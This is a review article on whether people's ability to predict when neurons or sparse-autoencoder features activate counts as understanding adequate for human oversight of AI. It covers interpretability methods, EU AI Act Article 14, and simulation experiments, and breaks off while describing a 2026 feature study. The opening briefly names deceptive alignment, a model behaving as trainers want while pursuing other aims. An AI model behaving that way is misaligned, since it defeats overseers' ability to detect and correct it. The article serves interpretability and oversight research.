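# Human simulatability of model components as a criterion for meaningful oversight

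## What does it mean for a person to simulate part of a model?

Simulatability measures how well someone can predict what a model, or a part of one, will do on inputs they have not seen. Interpretability researchers, who study what machine-learning systems have learned and why they behave as they do, first applied it to whole models small enough for a person to work through by hand. Many now apply it to the internal parts of large language models. They write a short description of a part, give it to a person or another language model, and check whether the reader can predict when the part will be active. If the predictions are accurate, the researchers often treat the part as understood.

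Much of the interest in such understanding comes from the problem of oversight. An overseer is a person whose job is to notice when an AI system goes wrong and who can act on it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an "interpretability gap" between what models do and what people know about how they do it. It argues that safety measures based on behaviour alone are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its trainers want while pursuing other aims. An overseer who could read the model's internals might catch a fault that does not show in its answers. But it is far from obvious that predicting when a part will be active amounts to reading it in that sense.

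### Neurons, features and descriptions

A neural network turns an input, such as a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by weights set during training, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, often one that replaces a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation on that input, and the neuron is active when its activation is above zero or some stated threshold. This arithmetic is well understood, but according to Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, it is unclear why these operations produce the behaviour that people see.

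An obvious way to start is to look at what activates a single neuron. Researchers who did this by hand in the 2010s found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Most neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Someone who had only the description "Korean text" would predict some of this neuron's activations and miss the rest.

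The usual explanation is superposition. A network can use more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap. Each pattern is a direction in the network's internal activity, and a direction that represents one concept is called a feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, observed this in tiny networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Overlapping directions interfere with one another, but this seldom does harm when features are rare, because they seldom occur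 together. A neuron then looks muddled because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the axes set by the architecture, one per neuron, need not line up with the directions learned in training.

Superposition may not be the only reason neurons are polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues imagine a single on-off neuron and four equally common situations, each followed by a different word. If the neuron fires for only one situation, the average prediction error (the cross-entropy loss) is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two, the error is ln 2, about 0.7, so training favors the polysemantic neuron even though nothing is in superposition.

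To get at features, Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite the first network's internal activity as a sum of a few features out of a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here x is the list of neuron activations on some input, each d is the fixed direction of one feature, each f(x) is that feature's activation, and b is a constant. Training penalises the autoencoder for the squared difference between the two sides, and also for the total of the feature activations, which pushes most of them to zero on any one input. From a layer of 512 neurons, the team obtained 4,096 features in the run they studied most closely. Of these, 168 were never active across 100 million examples, but others responded to DNA sequences, Hebrew or legal language. One author rated neurons and features without knowing which was which. The median neuron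 scored zero, meaning that no hypothesis about it came to mind, and the median feature scored 12, on a scale where anything above 8 seemed quite interpretable.

Neurons and features are both components, meaning internal parts whose value researchers can read off for each input. Unlike neurons, features depend on choices made in building the autoencoder. For example, a dictionary of 512 features contained one for base64, a way of writing data as text, while the dictionary of 4,096 contained three. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) concludes more generally that features are not a unique decomposition of a model's activity. Researchers also disagree about what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties of the input that people can understand, but hesitated because a model such as AlphaFold, which predicts how proteins fold, might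 detect a chemical structure that nobody yet understands. Limiting features to properties people can understand would make them simulatable almost by definition. Under a wider definition, some components may be impossible to describe briefly, and an overseer may need to know about exactly those components.

A description is the short text or set of examples that tells a person what a component responds to. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) treat it as a hypothesis in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. Even a good description matches a component's behaviour only roughly. The activations of the Hebrew feature, for instance, have a correlation of only 0.55 with the output of a simple program that detects Hebrew characters, perhaps partly because a second feature responds to the first byte of those characters. Descriptions can also cover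 what a component does to the model's output. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) found a feature that makes a model produce words related to reputation but has no simple description in terms of inputs.

### From working through a model to predicting it

Lipton (2016) used "simulatability" in a stricter sense in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A model was simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, "step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". Lipton admitted that "reasonable" is subjective but thought that, given the limits of human cognition, people could disagree about it by only a few orders of magnitude. The type of model does not by itself determine whether it is simulatable, because a deep decision tree or a long list of rules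 can be harder to work through than a compact neural network. The strict sense is still used for small models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

No large language model could pass Lipton's test. His second notion, decomposability, is closer to what researchers now ask of components. It requires each part of a model to have its own intuitive explanation. For example, a node in a decision tree might correspond to "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Elhage and colleagues want features to have the same property, because it would let people reason about a network without holding all of it in their heads. However, a part can look self-explanatory even when its meaning depends on the other parts. Lipton warned that in a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative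 depending on whether the model also includes old age or infancy.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) turned simulation into an experiment. In forward simulation, a person sees an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different one. Later studies often change the input instead and ask the person what the model will do. In all these experiments, the person only has to get the answer right, rather than carry out the model's calculation as Lipton required. This standard is much easier to meet, which makes it possible to test people on large networks, but a person can meet it in any way, including ways that have little to do with how the model works.

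Doshi-Velez and Kim were clear about where such experiments stand. They sorted evaluations of interpretability into three types:

- **Application-grounded:** people do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses with the system's help.
- **Human-grounded:** people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Forward and counterfactual simulation belong here.
- **Functionally grounded:** nobody takes part, and a formal proxy such as the sparsity of a model stands in for them, ideally after human experiments have validated it.

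They held that the three types must inform one another, so that the needs of the real task shape the simplified one. Under their scheme, success at simulation is a stand-in for success at the real task. If that task is oversight, somebody has to show that people who simulate well also oversee well.

Two things have changed since, the first being what people are asked to predict. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) applied forward simulation to units inside a network, by their own account for the first time. Participants saw images that strongly activated one unit of an image classifier and had to choose which of two new images would also do so. They were right 92% of the time with natural images as examples and 82% with synthetic ones, where guessing would give 50%. The task was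 about as easy as possible, because the new images came from the extremes of the unit's activation range. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) added a counterfactual version, in which people judged how covering part of an image would change a unit's activation. Predicting a unit's activation tells an overseer less directly about the model's behaviour than predicting its output does, because the activation is one number among thousands and its effect on the output has to be established separately.

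The other change is who makes the predictions. Human studies are slow and expensive, and as *ALMANACS* (2023) recounts, several groups had already trained or prompted models to replace people. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied this to components, using GPT-4 both to describe neurons and to predict their activations from the descriptions. The person or language model that makes the predictions is the simulator, and the agreement between predicted and real activations, usually a correlation, is the simulation score. Automation made it possible to describe components in bulk; Paulo and colleagues put the cost of describing a million features at $200. But Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, point out that what the test measures depends on the simulator. A high score from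 a language model shows that the description was enough for a language model, but not necessarily for a human overseer.

### Simulatability and faithfulness

A description is faithful if it matches what the model does. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and shows that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. In its example, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and do better at their task, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model had relied on.

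Researchers disagree somewhat about how simulatability relates to faithfulness. Poché and colleagues contrast faithfulness, which concerns how well an explanation fits the model, with simulatability, which concerns how somebody can use the explanation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, follow earlier work in treating simulatability as a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a human or a language model. This view has some merit, because an explanation that leads competent readers to wrong predictions has probably misdescribed the model.

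The reverse inference, from accurate predictions to a faithful explanation, is weaker. In its announcement of the work by Bills and colleagues, OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or counting sentences. The explanation "active on full stops" could predict the neuron's activity perfectly in either case, so it doesn't show which of the two the model is doing. An explanation can also be faithful without making simulation possible. A complete printout of a network's weights is accurate, but no one could predict anything from it in reasonable time.

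### Three forms of the criterion

The criterion is that a person understands a component well enough for oversight if they can use its description to predict when it will be active on inputs they have not seen. People can mean three different things by this.

The weak form of the criterion is that successful prediction is evidence of understanding. Lamsiyah and colleagues take roughly this view of descriptions, counting correct predictions on unseen examples, both active and inactive, as moderate evidence for a description. They ask for hard cases and counterexamples before they call the evidence stronger. Successful prediction is better evidence of understanding when fewer people succeed without it. Suppose two people in ten understand a component as an overseer should, and both predict it well. If four of the other eight also predict it well, one in three good predictors understands the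 component. That proportion rises to two in three if only one of the eight predicts it well.

Under the necessary form of the criterion, someone who cannot predict when a model's components will be active cannot oversee the model. A single overseer who reliably caught a model's faults from its outputs, without knowing anything about its components, would be a counterexample.

Under the sufficient form, being able to predict a component is all the understanding that oversight needs. This view tends to be implied by how people label their measurements more than it is argued for. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), a critique of feature extraction, quotes a description of the standard procedure in which the correlation between predicted and actual activations "is that feature's interpretability score". By contrast, Bricken and colleagues say that for a set of features to be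 useful in interpreting a network, people must be able to interpret both when each feature is active and what it does downstream, and the features together must account for a significant part of what the layer does. In their main run, the features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution to the model's predictive performance, a figure they treat with caution. Someone who could predict all of those features perfectly would still be missing about a fifth of that contribution.

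Either of the stronger forms implies the weak form, because a success that guarantees understanding, or that understanding always produces, must be some evidence of it. The reverse does not hold. Good simulation scores can keep adding support for the weak form without bearing on the other two, which depend on what an overseer has to know.

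## What must a person know to oversee an AI system?

Whether overseers need to predict how a model's components behave depends on what they must be able to do, and having a person present does very little to ensure meaningful oversight. AI developers often answer public worries by promising a "human in the loop", but *Humanwashing* (2026) finds too little examination of what human oversight means. In the worst cases, human oversight is almost meaningless. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) recounts reports of military officers who approved the outputs of AI targeting systems in as little as twenty seconds. They used the time mainly to confirm one demographic characteristic, and neither examined nor understood how the system classified people.

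The officers were approving by rote. Apart from the one detail they checked, they would have said yes whether the system was right or wrong. An effective overseer needs some way to tell whether the system is right, and the power to act on that judgment.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets a higher bar. It covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that identify people remotely from biometric data. Under the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, people must be able to oversee these systems effectively while they are in use, so as to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must reach its deployer (the organisation that uses it) in a form that enables overseers to:

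- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret its output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools available
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, for instance with a stop button

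An overseer therefore needs both knowledge of the system and power over it. The article requires knowledge of the system's capacities, limitations and outputs, but does not mention its internal parts. A doctor who knew from experience which scans an AI tool tends to misread might meet the standard without knowing what a feature or a neuron is.

Article 14 does not apply yet. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act in July 2026, it will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Systems already on the market by then will generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025)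 briefing, updated in October 2026, gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Companies preparing for Article 14 therefore still have no official standard for how much an overseer must understand.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

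Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a more general account in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person is an effective overseer if and only if that person meets four conditions.

An overseer needs causal power, the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it. A broken stop button or an override that the organisation ignores doesn't give anyone this power. The overseer also needs self-control, the ability to choose a course of action and carry it out. Someone who watches a fleet of autonomous vehicles in which almost nothing ever happens may be unable to stay focused. The overseer must also have fitting intentions, meaning that they want to reduce the risks. A racist who overruled an admissions system whenever it ranked people of colour highly could meet every other condition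 and still make the outcome worse.

The remaining condition is epistemic access, or sufficient knowledge of the situation. For Sterz and colleagues, this includes knowing what the system is doing, what state it is in, what risks and benefits it brings, how the overseer can influence it, what each intervention would lead to and which of those effects are most desirable. The overseer can be unsure or even ignorant about some of this, as long as they know enough to do the job. How well a person must understand a system therefore depends on what that person is there to prevent.

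For Sterz and colleagues, moral responsibility also requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A person who could not have known that a system was failing is therefore not morally responsible for the result, whatever their job title, though organisations may still blame them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can leave individuals with the responsibility for preventing harm but no real ability to do so.

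Article 14 only partly covers these conditions. It contains little that corresponds to fitting intentions, because the law regulates what people do rather than why they do it. Sterz and colleagues also point out that it omits the system's input, which an overseer may need to understand as much as the output. In their list of factors that could help or hinder oversight, making the system more understandable contributes only to epistemic access, whereas training the overseer can contribute to all four conditions. Even a perfect description of every component would therefore not help an overseer who is tired or whose objections are ignored.

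### Where the definitions disagree

Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become less likely and less severe. Sterz and colleagues look instead at the condition of the overseer. A badly informed overseer may prevent a disaster by luck, and so meet the first standard but not the second. Results are the better test when evaluators can measure them. But serious failures are rare, and none has happened in use before a system's release, so evaluators often have to assess what the overseer knows and can do instead.

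A sharper disagreement is over whether someone who must approve every output counts as an overseer. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare such a person to a gate, because the system can't produce a decision without them. An overseer is more like a switch, because the system runs by default and the overseer can stop or redirect it. An overseer must also be "systematically prepared" and in a position to monitor and intervene so as to reduce risks substantially. On this view, approving every decision does not make someone an overseer, although the same person may hold both roles. Sterz and colleagues do not make this distinction, so under their definition, someone who approves every output and meets the four conditions would seem to qualify.

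A person at the gate sees every case, but a person at the switch has to know enough to work out which cases deserve a closer look. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops in which computer scientists and psychologists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. Participants felt better about approaches such as learning the system's strengths and weaknesses to find points it had wrongly awarded. The workshops recorded participants' experiences rather than how many errors they caught, so they are better evidence of what overseers want to know than of what helps them catch errors.

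Definitions also differ on when oversight takes place. Article 14 covers the period when a system is in use. Baum and Laux likewise leave out design choices and audits after the fact, but they include periodic reviews of a running system and limits that people set in advance. People can't step in during a car's emergency braking, for example, but they can adjust how readily the car brakes. Gaube and colleagues include developers who retrain or redesign a system after watching it over time. *Beyond Procedural Compliance* (2025) goes furthest, extending oversight to shaping the conditions under which AI systems develop.

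### Operators, developers and auditors

Component descriptions are much more useful to some overseers than to others. An operator checks single decisions. For example, a radiologist who corrects an AI-generated report has the patient's scan, the system's output and years of medical training, and may have only minutes to decide. The radiologist is unlikely to see the model's components unless somebody builds a warning system on top of them, and can usually deal with a bad output by rejecting it.

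A developer or auditor who inspects a model before release may have weeks to do it, access to the model's internals, and the power to retrain it or advise against its release, but they have to judge how it will behave on cases that have not come up yet. EU law treats such checks separately from Article 14 of the AI Act. The amended Act puts the EU's AI Office in charge of assessing and testing certain high-risk systems before they reach the market.

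An auditor who can spot faults and act on them is as much an overseer as the operator is, though Baum and Laux would exclude auditors whose work ends before deployment. The claim that overseers must be able to simulate a model's components is hard to believe for operators, who already reject bad outputs without knowing anything about components. It is a more serious proposal for people who inspect a model's insides.

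### Obstacles to monitoring and intervening

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal-detection task, in which the overseer looks for cues that something is wrong and decides when the evidence is strong enough to act. The cues must be available, and the overseer must notice and interpret them correctly. False alarms matter too. Suppose 10 of a system's 1,000 outputs are wrong, and an overseer spots 8 of them but also objects to 5% of the sound ones. That makes about 58 objections, of which only about one in seven is justified. If each unjustified objection leads to a worse decision, this overseer could do more harm than good.

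Some cues, such as unfair treatment of one group of people, emerge only across many decisions, so an operator who looks at one case at a time will miss them. Overseers can also miss visible cues because of automation bias, which is especially likely when a system works well, since it is then reasonable to turn one's attention elsewhere. Seeing the system's output first can also anchor a person's judgement, so Sterz and colleagues suggest that overseers might form their own view of a case before the system shows them its answer. Over time, relying on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it.

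To intervene, an overseer needs authority, skill and willingness to act, and the intervention must be feasible in the time available. Productivity targets can discourage intervention by rewarding people for accepting outputs quickly. Accountability requirements can also discourage it, because someone who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output pass.

Component descriptions could give an overseer more cues, but the overseer would still have to pick out the important ones and interpret them correctly. Gaube and colleagues conclude from earlier research that explanations and transparency do not guarantee real understanding or reliable intervention. Baum and Laux also worry about the overseer's independence. They imagine an intensive care clinician who has worked with an AI warning system for so long that they have adopted its way of assessing risk, which makes its mistakes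 harder to notice. Someone who knows a model only through descriptions of its features might have a similar problem, particularly if another language model wrote the descriptions.

### Five abilities

The following list is this reference's own synthesis. It turns the knowledge that Sterz and colleagues, Article 14 and Gaube and colleagues call for into things a person can do, and adds an ability that concerns components. The examples use a hypothetical AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans.

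| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | A radiologist sees that the tool has started to miss small bleeds that it used to catch. |
| Anticipate behaviour in new conditions | Before the hospital switches to a new scanner, an auditor predicts that the tool will mistake the scanner's image noise for bleeding. |
| Know what a component's activity leads to | A developer finds a feature that is active on scans with metal implants and establishes that it lowers the tool's estimate of bleeding. |
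| Know where to intervene and what will follow | The developer works out that switching the feature off would recover some missed bleeds but make the tool mistake implants for blood. |
| Know the limits of one's own understanding | The auditor cannot explain a tenth of the tool's errors, says so, and advises against using it without a radiologist. |

Few overseers need all five to the same degree. A person may not need to know anything about a model's internals to notice that something is wrong, and experimenters can test this ability by seeing whether people catch a model's mistakes. Knowing what a component's activity leads to matters mainly to people who draw conclusions from components or change them, such as auditors who look for hidden faults in language models. Anyone who intervenes needs to know what will follow, but an operator who rejects the tool's output may only need to know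 what will happen to the patient.

The last ability differs from the awareness of automation bias in Article 14. Automation bias is trusting the system too much, and a person can guard against it while still trusting their own understanding of the system too much. Sterz and colleagues allow overseers some gaps in their knowledge if they know enough overall, but an overseer who can't tell whether they know enough won't know when to ask for help or halt the system.

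Simulation tests for components don't directly measure any of the five abilities. They come closest to measuring the ability to anticipate behaviour in new conditions, but only for one part of the system. For example, someone using the imaginary scan tool could predict perfectly that the feature will be active on scans with metal implants, yet not know that the feature makes the tool miss bleeds.

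## How well can people predict when a component will be active?

People can usually tell which of two inputs activates a component if one activates it strongly and the other hardly at all. They do worse when the difference is smaller, and descriptions tend to match a component's activity only loosely when tested on all inputs. Most of the good results come from tests that leave out difficult cases, so a score means little unless readers know how the researchers chose the components and inputs.

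### Describe, simulate, compare

Many current tests descend from the 2023 work by Bills and colleagues at OpenAI, who applied one procedure to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. It has three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages that activate the neuron strongly, along with the neuron's activation on each token (a word or piece of a word). It then writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
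2. GPT-4 reads only the description and some other passages, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. A program compares the predictions with the real activations.

People can do either of the first two steps, and OpenAI hired contractors to write descriptions and to evaluate them.

The simulation score from the third step is usually a correlation:

r = Σ(p − p̄)(a − ā) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(a − ā)²)

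Here a is the real activation on a token, p is the predicted one, a bar marks an average, and the sums run over all tokens. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

Suppose the real activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 4 and 8, and the simulator predicts 0, 2, 4 and 10. The averages are 3 and 4, the top of the fraction is 48, and the bottom is √(56 × 44), or about 49.6. The score is therefore about 0.97, even though the simulator predicted activity on the second token, where the neuron was inactive. Large activations dominate the sums, so a simulator that gets them right can be wrong about some of the inactive tokens and still score well. The score also doesn't depend on the scale of the predictions, so doubling all of them would leave it unchanged.

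The choice of test passages also affects the score. Most neurons are seldom active, so a random sample of text may contain hardly any activity to predict. OpenAI therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random passages and passages that activate the neuron most, according to the course notes *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024). Such a mixture contains far more strong activity than ordinary text.

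OpenAI found just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, with descriptions that scored at least 0.8. A correlation of 0.8 means that the predictions account for 64% of the variation in the activations. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and most of the high-scoring neurons were not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and fell steeply as the subject model grew, which is discouraging for overseeing large models this way.

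Part of the problem was the choice to describe neurons. In one layer where the neurons averaged 0.147, the team searched for directions in the model's activity that were easier to describe. They alternated between writing a description of a direction and adjusting the direction to fit the predictions better. The final directions averaged 0.718, which is higher than about 98.5% of the neurons, according to Atkinson and Feucht. But the team had optimised these directions for the same score they reported, so the result shows that a model contains some predictable directions, not that its activity is predictable in general.

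People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4, and according to Atkinson and Feucht, GPT-4 had not reached human performance as a simulator either. Some of the low scores may therefore be due to GPT-4's limitations, since a person might have written a better description or predicted the neuron's activity more accurately from the same one. Revising descriptions after looking for counterexamples also raised the scores.

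OpenAI checked the score in two ways. People tended to prefer the descriptions that scored well, which makes it less likely that GPT-4's descriptions carried information that its simulator could use but people couldn't. The team also tried replacing a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measuring how much the model's output changed. This took too much computation to do widely, but the correlation was a reasonable substitute. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) later applied a stricter standard to the same descriptions, requiring a neuron to be active on all the text that its description picks out and on nothing else.

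### Detection and fuzzing

Predicting a number for every token is slow, so Paulo and colleagues devised faster tests that need only yes-or-no answers about a feature. In detection, the simulator reads a description and a passage, and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the simulator decides whether those are the tokens that activate the feature. They reasoned that a feature is inactive on nearly all text, so most of the variation in its activity is in whether it is active at all.

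EleutherAI, the research group behind these tests, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad. It covers every passage that activates the feature (high recall), but also many that do not (low precision). The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it leaves out "won't", so it has high precision but low recall. A simulation score can easily hide the first mistake, because someone who predicts activity on every "stop" will still get a high correlation if the test passages contain few instances of "stop" where the feature is inactive.

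Detection does not show whether the simulator knows which token activates the feature. Fuzzing does, but a description can still do well on it by naming the right token and ignoring the context. A description that passes both tests is therefore more likely to be right about both the token and its context. In practice, EleutherAI's simulators were very bad at recognising wrongly marked passages, perhaps because the task was too hard for them.

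For each feature, EleutherAI's detection test used 50 passages that activated the feature, spread evenly from weak to strong activity, and 20 random passages that did not. Accuracy on the two tests correlated at 0.61 with simulation scores. Running either test on a million features with a small commercial model would have cost about $125 at July 2024 prices, compared with $4,700 for simulation.

Including weakly active passages makes this test fairer than one that uses only the strongest examples. EleutherAI found that these passages were harder to classify, and that descriptions written from the strongest examples alone were too narrow to cover them. But active passages are still heavily overrepresented, making up five out of seven in the test. Paulo and colleagues say that a feature is normally active in fewer than one in 10,000 contexts. Someone who wrongly flagged one in twenty inactive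 passages as active would therefore do well on the test, even though almost everything they flagged in ordinary text would be a false alarm.

When EleutherAI had a language model write new passages to fit the descriptions, many descriptions did not produce passages that activated the feature they described. The descriptions may have left out essential context, or the model may not have been good enough at writing examples.

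These results provide little evidence about how well people can predict when features will be active, because language models made the predictions whether a person or a model wrote the descriptions. One researcher wrote descriptions for 35 features and language models wrote them for 350, and the descriptions were similar. EleutherAI also noted that people do not always aim for high detection and fuzzing scores when they write descriptions, and may value things that these tests do not measure.

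### Choosing between two images

The largest experiments with human simulators used image classifiers and gave people examples instead of written descriptions. In the test by Borowski and colleagues, people use reference images to choose between two new images. They ran it first with 10 people and then with 23, using a classifier called Inception V1, also known as GoogLeNet.

People reached 92% accuracy with the natural photographs, which were meant only as a baseline, and did worse with the synthetic images. An algorithm made the synthetic images by adjusting a picture until it activated the unit as strongly as possible. Researchers had used such images for years to show what units respond to. Participants were also more confident with the photographs and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. With no reference images, they did little better than chance, so their success came from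 the references rather than from general expectations about classifiers.

Participants predicted more accurately when they saw more examples. With only one strongly activating image, their accuracy was 73% if it was a photograph and 65% if it was synthetic. Hand-picked units that other researchers had considered easy to interpret were only slightly easier to predict than random ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

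People familiar with this kind of network did no better than people who were not. The researchers had expected a difference, and with 23 participants they could have missed a small one. But if familiarity doesn't help, the task probably requires an eye for visual similarity more than knowledge of how the network works, so doing well at it is weak evidence of the understanding that an auditor needs.

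Borowski and colleagues made the task easy to get an upper limit on how helpful the images might be. Their results therefore provide little evidence about inputs that activate a unit moderately.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the same task to test whether larger models have more predictable units. This seemed possible because a larger model has more units to spread its concepts over and so might need less superposition. The team tested 767 randomly chosen units from nine models, which ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Some models had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. More than 1,900 crowd workers gave over 130,000 answers, with about 30 people judging each unit. The researchers gave everyone practice trials and feedback,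 and excluded people who failed attention checks or answered implausibly fast.

With natural photographs as references, accuracy was about 80% for every model. If people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, they knew it in about 60% of the trials and guessed right in half of the rest. None of the newer models was easier to predict than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine, and the most modern designs were somewhat harder. Models that classified images more accurately did not have more predictable units.

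The largest of these models is far smaller than today's language models, so the experiment cannot show what happens at their scale. But its result is consistent with OpenAI's finding that descriptions scored worse on larger language models. Neither result suggests that components will become easier to predict as models improve, unless developers train models to make them so or find better components to examine.

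The units were chosen at random, so this result is a better guide to a typical unit than hand-picked examples. But the images were the most extreme ones available, and accuracy fell sharply when Zimmermann and colleagues used images that activated the units less extremely. They concluded that the units' interpretability "is far more limited than it first appears".

### Judging a description across all inputs

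Before 2025, researchers who used crowd workers to evaluate written descriptions usually showed them the images that activated a unit most and asked whether the description fitted. This mainly measures recall. If a unit responds only to poodles but its description is "dog", every image raters see will contain a dog, so they will approve the description even though most dogs do not activate the unit.

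Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, set out to judge descriptions across all inputs instead. Their raters saw a description and 15 images at a time, and selected those that contained the described concept. The researchers then correlated these answers with the unit's real activations. In effect, the raters were predicting that the unit would be active wherever the concept appeared, although they never saw how the unit behaved.

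Doing this for a full set of test images, with three raters per image, would have cost about $600 per description. Raters also made mistakes about 13% of the time in a trial with five units that had clear concepts, such as "lizard". This error rate would not matter much for a common concept, but when a concept appears in only a few images, false alarms greatly outnumber correct finds and can ruin the correlation.

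To cut the cost, the team used importance sampling. A random sample of 90 images would often contain no example of a rare concept, so they favoured images that activated the unit strongly and in which an image-recognition model detected the concept. To correct for this selection, they weighted each answer in inverse proportion to the image's chance of being chosen, so an image ten times as likely to be chosen counted a tenth as much. This reduced the number of images they needed by a factor of about 30.

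To account for raters' mistakes, they used Bayes' rule to combine the answers with the known error rate and an initial estimate of how likely the concept was to appear. For example, if a concept appears in 1% of images and two raters, each with a 13% error rate, both report seeing it, the chance that it is there is still only 31%. Taking the initial estimate for each image from the image-recognition model reduced the number of ratings needed by a further factor of about five. Together, the two methods cut the estimated cost of the main study from $108,000 to $720.

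That study tested descriptions from five automatic methods on 100 random units in each of two image classifiers. Linear Explanations produced the best descriptions, but their average correlation with the real activations was only 0.19. CLIP-Dissect averaged 0.16, and the other three about 0.12. Two of those three used language models to write detailed descriptions, which were sometimes very accurate but varied more in quality. Oikarinen and colleagues think these methods did poorly partly because they focus on a unit's strongest activations and so produce descriptions that are too specific. Of the five methods, only Linear Explanations is designed to fit the whole range of activations.

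A correlation of 0.19 accounts for less than 4% of the variation in a unit's activations. Descriptions can be partly right and still score this low, because the raters could answer only yes or no, whereas activations vary in strength, and each description named a single concept, even for units that respond to several. Remaining mistakes in the ratings may also have lowered the scores. In the two-image task, by contrast, people chose the right image about 80% of the time when Zimmermann and colleagues tested versions of the same two classifiers. A unit can therefore seem well understood when people compare extreme examples but poorly understood when they check its description against the rest.

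Longer descriptions can predict activity more accurately. Linear Explanations can describe a unit as a weighted sum, such as three parts "dog" to two parts "cat". In an automated test on one of the classifiers, allowing such sums raised the average correlation from 0.30 to 0.35. The researchers point out that these descriptions are also harder to understand. A more accurate description could therefore be less useful to a person.

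The study covered only one late layer in each classifier, and crowd workers without specialist knowledge may favour simple descriptions over ones that use technical concepts. The methods based on language models might also do better on features from sparse autoencoders, which tend to respond to fewer unrelated things. The conference version, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), adds that the concepts used to validate the method were chosen to be relatively unambiguous, though some ambiguity remained. Raters might make more mistakes with less clearly defined concepts.

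### Recent tests with features

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 asked people to predict when sparse autoencoder features would be active. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) report the more impressive result in *Explanations that Transfer*, which studies a search system that matches medical questions with passages from the research literature. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the system's internal representations and had a language model describe its features. Five medical experts then read descriptions of 30 features. For each feature, they also read 15 passages on which it was active and 15 on which it was not, and rated how likely it was to be active on each passage, using a four-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes".

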